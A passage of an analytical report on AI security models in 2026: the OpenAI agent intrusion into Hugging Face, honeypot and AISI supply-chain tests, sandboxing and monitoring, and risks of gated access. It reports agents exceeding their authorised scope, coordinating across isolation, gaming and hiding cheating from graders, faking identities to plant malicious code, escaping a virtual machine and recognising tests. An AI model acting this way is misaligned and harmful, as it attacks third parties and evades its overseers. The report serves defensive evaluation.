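| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
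| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's own network |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

OpenAI therefore learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement and took four more days to recognise that its own agents were responsible. The announcement had already described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

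Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed but that together they opened a way in. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, noticed that whenever the agent tried a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The agent was apparently careful about damage, but it had no permission to be there. Hugging Face also found that the agents had reached five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmarks, along with internal credentials and a database, according to Dubach's (2026) summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company found no unauthorised software change that had shipped to users.

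METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments to inform the others.

Epoch AI argued that the agents' skill should not have surprised anyone, because earlier benchmarks had pointed to it. Those benchmarks had not measured whether a model would choose to commit what would be a serious crime for a human, just to cheat on a test.

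### Hard tasks and persistent agents

OpenAI's investigation suggests that the difficulty of the assignment strongly influenced that choice. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI was using had 898 tasks. No model had solved 198 of them, and some of those were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

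A penetration test can put an agent in the same position. The agent may find no way into the client's network, which is good news for the client. But an agent that treats this as failure and has plenty of time left may start to look at systems outside the agreed scope.

Training had also rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received credit for success. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

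The public versions of these models come with more protection. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the standing instructions and supporting software it uses in Codex. This could cut the rate at which they compromised out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate under the lighter research set-up. But 1% of a high rate may still be too much when each failure is a break-in at another company.

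### The honeypot test

For the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI measured this behaviour with ExploitGym Honeypot, a test based on the incident. According to Riley, the model gets a difficult assignment in an environment full of supporting services that OpenAI has deliberately made easy to compromise. Attacking any of those services counts as a scope violation, so a model can do well only by persisting with the hard target or giving up.

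OpenAI first ran the test without deployment safety instructions, the standing guidance a model gets in normal use. GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded its authorised scope in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI recorded no violations by GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI added the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate also fell to zero.

Riley gives these results as percentages without the number of runs, so it is hard to tell how precise the smallest figures are. A rate of 0.07% could come from one violation in about 1,430 runs or from seven in 10,000. In the first case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.002% to 0.39%.

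A tester who sees no violations in *n* independent runs can be 95% confident only that the model's true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small and drops to 5% when *np* is about 3.

| Runs with no violations | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Violations per 100,000 runs at that limit |
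|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,430 | 0.21% | 210 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

If OpenAI ran Astra 1,430 times without a violation, Astra's true violation rate could still be as high as 0.21%, three times the rate measured for GPT-6 Cyber. The results would then not be good evidence that Astra is safer, or that the safety instructions work. Even if the instructions had no effect, a model with a true rate of 0.07% would complete 1,430 runs without a violation about 37% of the time.

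The evidence for an improvement over GPT-5.6-Cyber is much stronger. At that model's rate of 5.51%, 1,430 runs would produce about 79 violations, so luck could not plausibly explain seeing only one. OpenAI evidently made its specialised model much less likely to exceed its authorised scope when given this kind of opportunity.

Even at a rate of 0.07%, 100,000 runs would produce 70 violations, compared with 5,510 at GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate. A team that ran the model 1,000 times would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. These estimates assume that every run contains the honeypot's temptations. Ordinary work may contain fewer, which would lower the real figure, but a real network can also contain temptations that OpenAI did not think to include.

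Violations might also come in clusters. The calculation assumes that each run is independent, but in July hundreds of agents joined the same attack after sharing information. If agents can communicate, a customer might see no violations for months and then many in one weekend.

### Simulated supply-chain attacks

Britain's AISI got a far less reassuring result for Astra when it studied supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. The institute had recently seen agents take unsanctioned action on the live internet. This happened in ten of the 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges that it ran with several models between 25 and 28 July. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two.

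In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. To AISI's knowledge, none of the 19 actions did any real harm.

Unclear instructions may have contributed. AISI had meant the agents to attack only its simulated networks, but nobody had explicitly told them how they could use their open internet access, according to OpenAI's account of the tests. A human tester would probably have known not to deceive a volunteer programmer, even without a written rule against it.

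AISI then looked for the same behaviour in Astra before the model's public release, this time without a live internet connection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how testers gave the model a cyber evaluation in Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, including the results of each command. Astra could therefore attempt anything without touching a real system. AISI switched off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would try if nothing intervened.

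Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), an article by a German consultancy, gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a quarter of Astra's rate. AISI also found a lower rate for GPT-5.5 than for Astra. Much of what Astra did resembled the July case. *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges...* (Gooding, 2026) describes how it used fake GitHub accounts and deceptive requests to add malicious code to simulated projects while trying to solve a capture-the-flag exercise.

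Telling the models their limits helped only partly. ctsd reports that Astra got around explicit protections in a significant share of the attempts. GPT-6 Cyber had no recorded violations on OpenAI's honeypot once it had safety instructions.

### Why the two results differ

GPT-6 Cyber came out five weeks after AISI published its results, so the comparison has to use Astra, which scored 0% on one test and 29.2% on the other. The two organisations disagree about whether Astra is an improvement. OpenAI concluded from its own alignment tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

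This is partly because the tests give the model different opportunities to exceed its scope. The honeypot's forbidden targets are vulnerable services close to the assignment, much like those OpenAI's agents exploited in July. AISI was looking for attacks through outside software projects and their maintainers. A model could learn to leave a vulnerable neighbouring server alone without learning not to deceive a maintainer.

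Training may have widened the gap. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident before it released Astra, so it had good reason to train against a repeat. A good test score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations the more closely the test resembles the model's training examples. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and how the honeypot related to the training and the incident.

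A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Astra's system card has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI advises readers to consider its findings on test recognition alongside the absence of observed failures.

Recognising the test could distort the two results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a trap has good reason to leave the honeypot's easy services alone, so its score might be better than its behaviour at work. In AISI's simulation, a model that realises the open-source project is imaginary may see no harm in attacking it, which would make its score worse. The AISI result still matters, because a model that is being tested can harm real targets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, were taking a test at the time. In a passage Willison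 quotes from its paper on the July runs, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would leave its scope during a client's penetration test. AISI removed the classifiers and used a simulated environment, while OpenAI tested only one type of temptation. A security team that plans around 0.07% would be relying on the more favourable test. The honeypot result suggests that a developer can train away a failure it already knows about, but AISI's simulations, and the real attempts that preceded them, suggest that other failures remain.

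### Limits that do not depend on obedience

A security team can also restrict what an agent is able to do, so that less depends on its decisions. The basic measure is to run the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. Such isolation can fail, as it did in the July incident. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared a service that had one, and they found flaws in it that its maker didn't know about.

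OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a breach of one layer should not be enough for the code to escape. It is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach. On 1 October, AISI described security changes to its test environment and acknowledged that it had more to do.

**Outbound connections.** For a penetration test, the team can let the agent's machine contact only the addresses the client has listed. The agent then couldn't open an account on a code-hosting site or collect leaked passwords from the web, even if it tried. The restriction is less useful when a forbidden system is on the same network as the target, as in the honeypot. In that case, the team needs separate rules for each machine, and the client has to know which machines it owns.

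These restrictions also make the agent somewhat less useful. Security work often involves installing tools and reading documentation, which is why OpenAI gave its agents a package service. A team can reduce this problem by installing what the agent needs beforehand and then closing the connection.

**Credentials.** Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for the package service, and agents turned that ordinary access into administrator control. Each agent should have its own login, which gives only the access the test requires and expires when the test ends. Staff also need to replace every password and key after an incident. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Narrow credentials don't stop an agent from using others it finds elsewhere, such as the 14 belonging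 to Hugging Face's users, so they work best alongside restricted connections.

**Monitoring and the power to stop.** OpenAI has expanded the automated monitors that check its agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An hour also looks fast enough for a similar attack, since the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrative access across several clusters. But the responders on 27 June had an alarm and a correct diagnosis and still let the run continue, so making pausing the default matters as much as the faster alarm.

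**Human approval.** A person can also check an action before the agent takes it. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

People cannot review everything an agent does. The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over five days, or about 3,500 a day. Anyone asked to approve that many would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require approval only for a few kinds of action, such as contacting a new address, using a credential the agent has found, creating an account or changing data.

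A human check of this kind stopped the attack on the open-source project in July, but the intended victim did the checking. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK called the margin thin because it depended on one person's vigilance. The commentator recommended that security teams block agents' internet access by default and watch them in real time. The team running the agent is better able to catch such a mistake than a volunteer who doesn't know a test is under way.

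## Risks that remain after access is limited

An AI company can vet its customers carefully and still fail to keep a security model's abilities away from attackers. People without approval may gain access to the model, the flaws it finds may leak or go unfixed, and a rival may release a similarly capable model that anyone can use. The register below lists nine of these risks. Agents that act outside their authorised scope and users who bypass the model's safeguards can make any of them worse.

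Some risks concern a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.

| Risk | Route to harm | Evidence | Remaining safeguard | Sign that it is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or shared account | Someone works under an approved user's name | Attackers have used credentials stolen from Anthropic's enterprise customers | Hardware keys, short-lived credentials, network limits | Logins from unfamiliar networks |
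| Contractor or insider | A person with legitimate access lets others in | Outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview from its first day | Tight limits on suppliers' access; usage logs | Use that matches no assigned project |
| Approved user turns to misuse | A vetted team attacks systems without permission | Indirect: a state-linked group misused an ungated Claude model in 2025 | Review of whole accounts | Work against many unrelated organisations |
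| Theft of weights | A thief runs a private copy | Indirect: a model escaped from isolated machines in tests | Encryption, restricted access, isolation | Very large, unexplained data transfers |
| Leaked list of flaws | An attacker learns of flaws before their makers fix them | Thousands of confirmed flaws await a fix | Fast reporting; publishing hashes instead of details | Attacks on flaws that only the finder and maker knew about |
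| Leaked exploit | Attack code written for a test reaches a criminal | Precedent from 2017 | Isolated testing; deletion after the test | The same code in an unrelated attack |
| Slow fixes | An attacker studies a published fix and attacks machines that lack it | An open-weight model did this to six Firefox releases | Faster releases; automatic updates | Attacks within days of a fix |
| Withheld cryptographic weakness | Someone else finds it before systems change | Two companies found such weaknesses separately | Secrecy; a move to newer standards | Forged signatures or unexplained decryption |
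| Rival or open-weight model | Attackers use a model that no gate covers | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British government tests | Patching and ordinary network defences | Skilled attacks from groups that previously lacked the skill |

### Outsiders and Mythos Preview

A handful of people without approval reportedly started using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, relying on documents and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group came from a private online forum and had used the model regularly since gaining access, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member was a third-party contractor, which partly explains how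 the group got in, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its core systems.

Outsiders very likely used the model, since Bloomberg's evidence included a live demonstration. It is much less certain what they did with it. Bloomberg's source said that nobody used it for security work, and Anthropic was still investigating when it made its statement. Two weeks is also a long time with a model of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, a later and stronger model, built a working attack on a current browser in only 41 hours.

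Anthropic had chosen its partners one by one, but the incident exposed a gap in vetting, because staff at its suppliers can reach a model without applying to use it. Phishing-resistant logins do little to stop a contractor from signing in properly and sharing the access. To catch that, someone has to compare how the account is used with the work its owner is supposed to be doing.

### Approved users who turn to misuse

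The clearest evidence about determined misuse comes from a model to which access was not limited. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had found and shut down. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80 to 90% of the intrusion work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. SecureWorld (2025) reported that they targeted about 30 organisations and that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025). The attackers breached a small number of them.

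The attackers needed no special approval, so the campaign didn't test vetting. But it does show that a capable group was willing to run its operation on an American company's monitored service. The monitoring eventually detected the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

A state-backed group would gain a lot from approved access, because it would get a stronger model that blocked fewer requests and its activity would look more like that of the other approved security teams. It would first have to pass identity and company checks, but a state could probably manage that by setting up a front company or recruiting someone at a genuine one. Once the group was approved, the developer would depend on account review to detect it.

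Nearly all the public evidence about the 2025 campaign comes from Anthropic, which could report only what it detected. One campaign caught in a year could mean that such campaigns are rare or that most go unnoticed.

### Theft of the weights

A thief with the weights would still face the model's trained refusals, but according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. A cyber-permissive model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber would have little refusal training to reverse.

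OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, so a stolen file is useless without the key. However, a model cannot answer requests while its weights are encrypted, so the machines that run it must hold a usable copy. An intruder who controlled those machines, or an employee with access to the keys, could get around the encryption.

OpenAI also isolates high-risk model code in virtual machines, but the models are becoming good at escaping. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine used to contain agents, and the model succeeded three times. In the last escape, it found three zero-days without help and combined them into a working exploit. The Hugging Face incident, which began inside OpenAI's research network, shows that a threat to the weights could also come from the company's own agents.

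Model weights are stored in very large files, so an unexplained transfer of that size out of the network should raise an alarm. If the developer misses it, the next sign might be an attack that requires capabilities only a gated model has, and by then the developer could no longer withdraw the stolen copy.

### Flaws found faster than anyone repairs them

The flaws that honest users find are also dangerous until someone repairs them, because an attacker who obtained a list of them could skip most of the searching.

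Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November 2026, according to the company's published count. By comparison, 48,172 vulnerabilities were disclosed worldwide in 2025, according to VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder*. Most of Anthropic's candidates still await independent review, but outside firms have checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. The Decoder recorded the same counts in May, so the two sets of figures can be compared to see the trend.

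| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled between the two counts, even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. In those 164 days, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532. At that pace, maintainers would have needed nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws that remained on 2 November, even if Anthropic had reported no more.

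That estimate is probably too gloomy. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without independent review, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers may decide that others aren't worth fixing, and many reports were only weeks old. But a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if no one has installed it. Anthropic also acknowledges that it and its partners hold many confirmed flaws they have not yet had the capacity to report, and anyone who stole the details would have a large supply of zero-days. The outside firms' figures suggest there are about 4,100 of these flaws (6,009 confirmed, less the 1,862 reported after review).

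OpenAI also holds details of unrepaired software flaws. In August, it said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system that could give an ordinary user higher privileges. The company was still working with partners to disclose and repair them.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which launched the programme of the same name, conceded that "discovery alone does not protect users" and that many maintainers already had too many reports to sort through. To deal with this problem, the programme, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, sends an engineer to work on an open-source project for a week and write fixes as well as bug reports.

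Maintainers have accepted patches for 472 (23%) of the 2,055 issues on the programme's dashboard, which covers 72 codebases. Engineers have written patches for another 207 (10%), and the remaining 1,376 (67%) have none. These counts may miss progress on issues reported privately. In June, Trail of Bits warned in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that its public tally at the time left out work that projects handled through private channels.

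Maintainers have accepted about 70% of the patches that engineers wrote (472 of 679), so most of the backlog consists of issues for which nobody has written a patch. Patch the Planet's 23% is nearly twice Anthropic's 12%, which is consistent with maintainers needing fixes more than reports. The comparison is rough because the programmes count different things and Patch the Planet chooses its projects.

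Approved users produce exploits as well as lists of flaws, and a leaked exploit is ready to use. In 2017, for example, hackers published an attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world, even though Microsoft had already released a fix.

### Fixes that show attackers where to look

Attackers can learn from a fix before users have it, because open-source projects usually publish the code change before they ship the update. Exploiting this interval, called the patch gap, used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

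By October, attackers no longer needed Mythos Preview to do this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when that version came out. The attacks would have stolen files from a user who merely visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days to build, and no provider's safeguards stopped the work.

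The whole experiment was much more expensive. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Chrome without a successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

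Firefox is also the best example of what early access can do for defenders. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms, so not all of the gain came from access. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla predicted that defenders could now win "decisively".

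Five months later, a model that anyone could download was breaking into each new release of the same browser. Mozilla's repairs were still useful, since an attacker would otherwise have had hundreds more flaws to choose from. But finding and fixing flaws early is not enough if the fixes take days to reach users. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but the fastest attack took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

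Fixes for most software reach users far more slowly than browser fixes do. According to VPN Central's summary of data from the security company Qualys, the median repair on infrastructure systems can take months. Qualys recommends multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays exposed. By that measure, a few servers left unpatched for long enough can matter more than a thousand laptops that update overnight.

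### Cryptographic weaknesses without a quick fix

Some weaknesses are in mathematics that much of the internet depends on, so no single vendor can patch them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards on commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

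The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect it. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies would switch their own systems by mid-2027, although they had originally planned to take several years. Other organisations may be slower, and switching does not protect encrypted data that somebody has already copied.

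In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published its findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Publishing the details helped cryptographers and put nobody at risk, because neither result affected any system in use. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a weakness affects cryptography that people rely on today.

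Without the details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the December findings are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that two US government notices from 2 December seem to disagree. In one, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses mainly endanger a few high-value targets, but that is a guess.

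Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that a third could, although the two may not have found the same weaknesses. Both companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### Models that the gate does not cover

In June, Anthropic predicted that rivals would soon match Mythos. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them or ban a user. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". It also acknowledges that organisations benefit from being able to run such models privately and adapt them to their own work.

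Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at security work. AISI's July study used 70 short tasks and a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's combined index of security benchmarks. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

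| Measured by | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models on the index | 6 to 7 months |
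| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026; weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different skills. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Its later results suggest that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July, while open-weight models have become much more capable.

Whether any of them has matched Mythos Preview depends on the skill. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote on 29 September that models with a similar ability to build complete exploits "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox attacks support their main point. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 also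 carried out some successful multistage attacks and violated the testers' instructions.

None of this shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Six out of six Firefox releases is also not a better result than eight out of 18 Firefox patches, because GLM-5.3 could pick the most promising fix in each release and only had to read a file.

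The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. It performed about as well as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's three new networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. By November, anyone could probably download a model as good as Mythos Preview at attacking company networks. AISI's result does not show whether Kimi is as good as Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in heavily tested software.

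### How long the head start lasted

At the usual lag of six to seven months from 7 April, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between 7 October and 7 November 2026. This projection came close, even though Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend on exploits, which made a longer wait reasonable to expect.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 7 April |
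|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 6 July | Usual disclosure deadline for a flaw found on the first day | 90 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks | 129 |
| 28 August | End of Z.ai's two-week delay | 143 |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that models with similar exploit skills have arrived | 175 |
| 7 October to 7 November | Date projected from Epoch AI's lag | 183 to 214 |
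| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 208 or more |

The head start therefore lasted five to seven months, depending on whether it ended with GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic notes that if a patch comes out sooner, the wait is about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

A head start of five to seven months is long enough to fix a flaw found in the first week, provided the maker responds on time and users update promptly, but it is too short for many flaws in infrastructure. If a maker released a fix on 6 July and a typical operator took four months to install it, half of the vulnerable systems would still be exposed on 6 November. If the flaw was only found in July, even more would be exposed. Little of the work was complete when the head start ended. By Anthropic's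 count, 88% of the flaws it had reported still had no known patch on 2 November.

It is harder to say whether attackers have begun to exploit the gap. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses "Black October", a name for that month's rush of critical vulnerability disclosures. Some people took it as the moment when the danger became real, but Lambert's best guess was that people were working harder behind the scenes to patch the internet. Either explanation would account for more disclosures, so their number can't settle the question. A count of successful attacks on flaws that already had a public fix would be more informative.

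### Whether gating only delays the defenders left out

Developers defend restricted access as a way to buy time. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter urging organisations to use what they called "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In June, Uren (2026) argued on Lawfare, a national security site, that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Z.ai raised a different objection when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them (Baptista and Chen).

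A temporary gate can still help, even though Uren's point limits how long gating can work. Mozilla fixed over a year's worth of bugs in one month while Mythos Preview was still restricted. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that even Z.ai, which accepted part of the argument for gating, gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 while it strengthened the model's controls. But two weeks is a very short head start when vendors commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw.

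Z.ai's objection is stronger for organisations with custom software, which Mozilla's repairs did not protect. These organisations could apply to use OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals, but Anthropic did not open applications for newer Mythos models to individuals until 6 October. By then, attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 without approval for more than a month.

Between April and August, attackers had no open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview for building exploits, so restricting access to it hindered them as well as delaying excluded defenders. The objection that such restrictions only delay defenders became much stronger from the autumn. Once a comparable open-weight model exists, a determined attacker can use it, and vetting mostly adds waiting time for honest users. This is a good reason to widen access to a restricted model as open-weight models approach it, and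 to keep the strictest limits for models that are still well ahead of them.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027 if the lag is four to seven months. By then, maintainers would have patched only about 200 to 500 more of the flaws Anthropic has reported, if they continued at their pace from May to November.

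## How outside testers examine the safeguards

As long as a closed model is more capable than open-weight models, attackers can use its extra capability only by getting past the developer's safeguards or stealing the weights. Outside testers therefore examine the safeguards separately from the model's capability. They test capability with the safeguards off, and test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get help that the model should refuse.

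Results from the two kinds of test are easy to confuse. AISI warned that GPT-6 Astra's results on the simulated network Zero Energy do not reflect how the model performs in public deployment. The test is good evidence that Astra needs strong safeguards, but it does not show whether its existing safeguards work.

### AISI's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a procedure for developers. The table compares this procedure with what OpenAI disclosed about Astra.

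| Step | What the developer should do | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Define what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop | They must stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish |
| Describe the safeguards | List every protection in the planned system | Refusals, filters, monitoring, action against accounts and trusted access |
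| Gather evidence | Run attacks and fixed tests, and involve outsiders | Jailbreak tests by OpenAI and four private organisations |
| Plan reassessment | Decide how to retest as new jailbreaks appear | Continued testing and a rapid-response programme |
| Decide whether it all suffices | Write a justification and let outsiders criticise it | A public summary of an internal report |

The first step turns a rule for users, such as "Users may not carry out cyberattacks", into a requirement that testers can check, such as "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". For the second step, AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which limit what someone with access can get from the model, from access safeguards, which keep people out. Maintenance safeguards, such as regular repairs, keep both effective. The procedure does not cover theft of the model.

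OpenAI's requirement for Astra is clear about the harm but is not quantified. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them take "considerable time and effort" to find. The public summary does not specify how much time and effort would be enough for Astra's safeguards to suffice.

### How testers measure resistance

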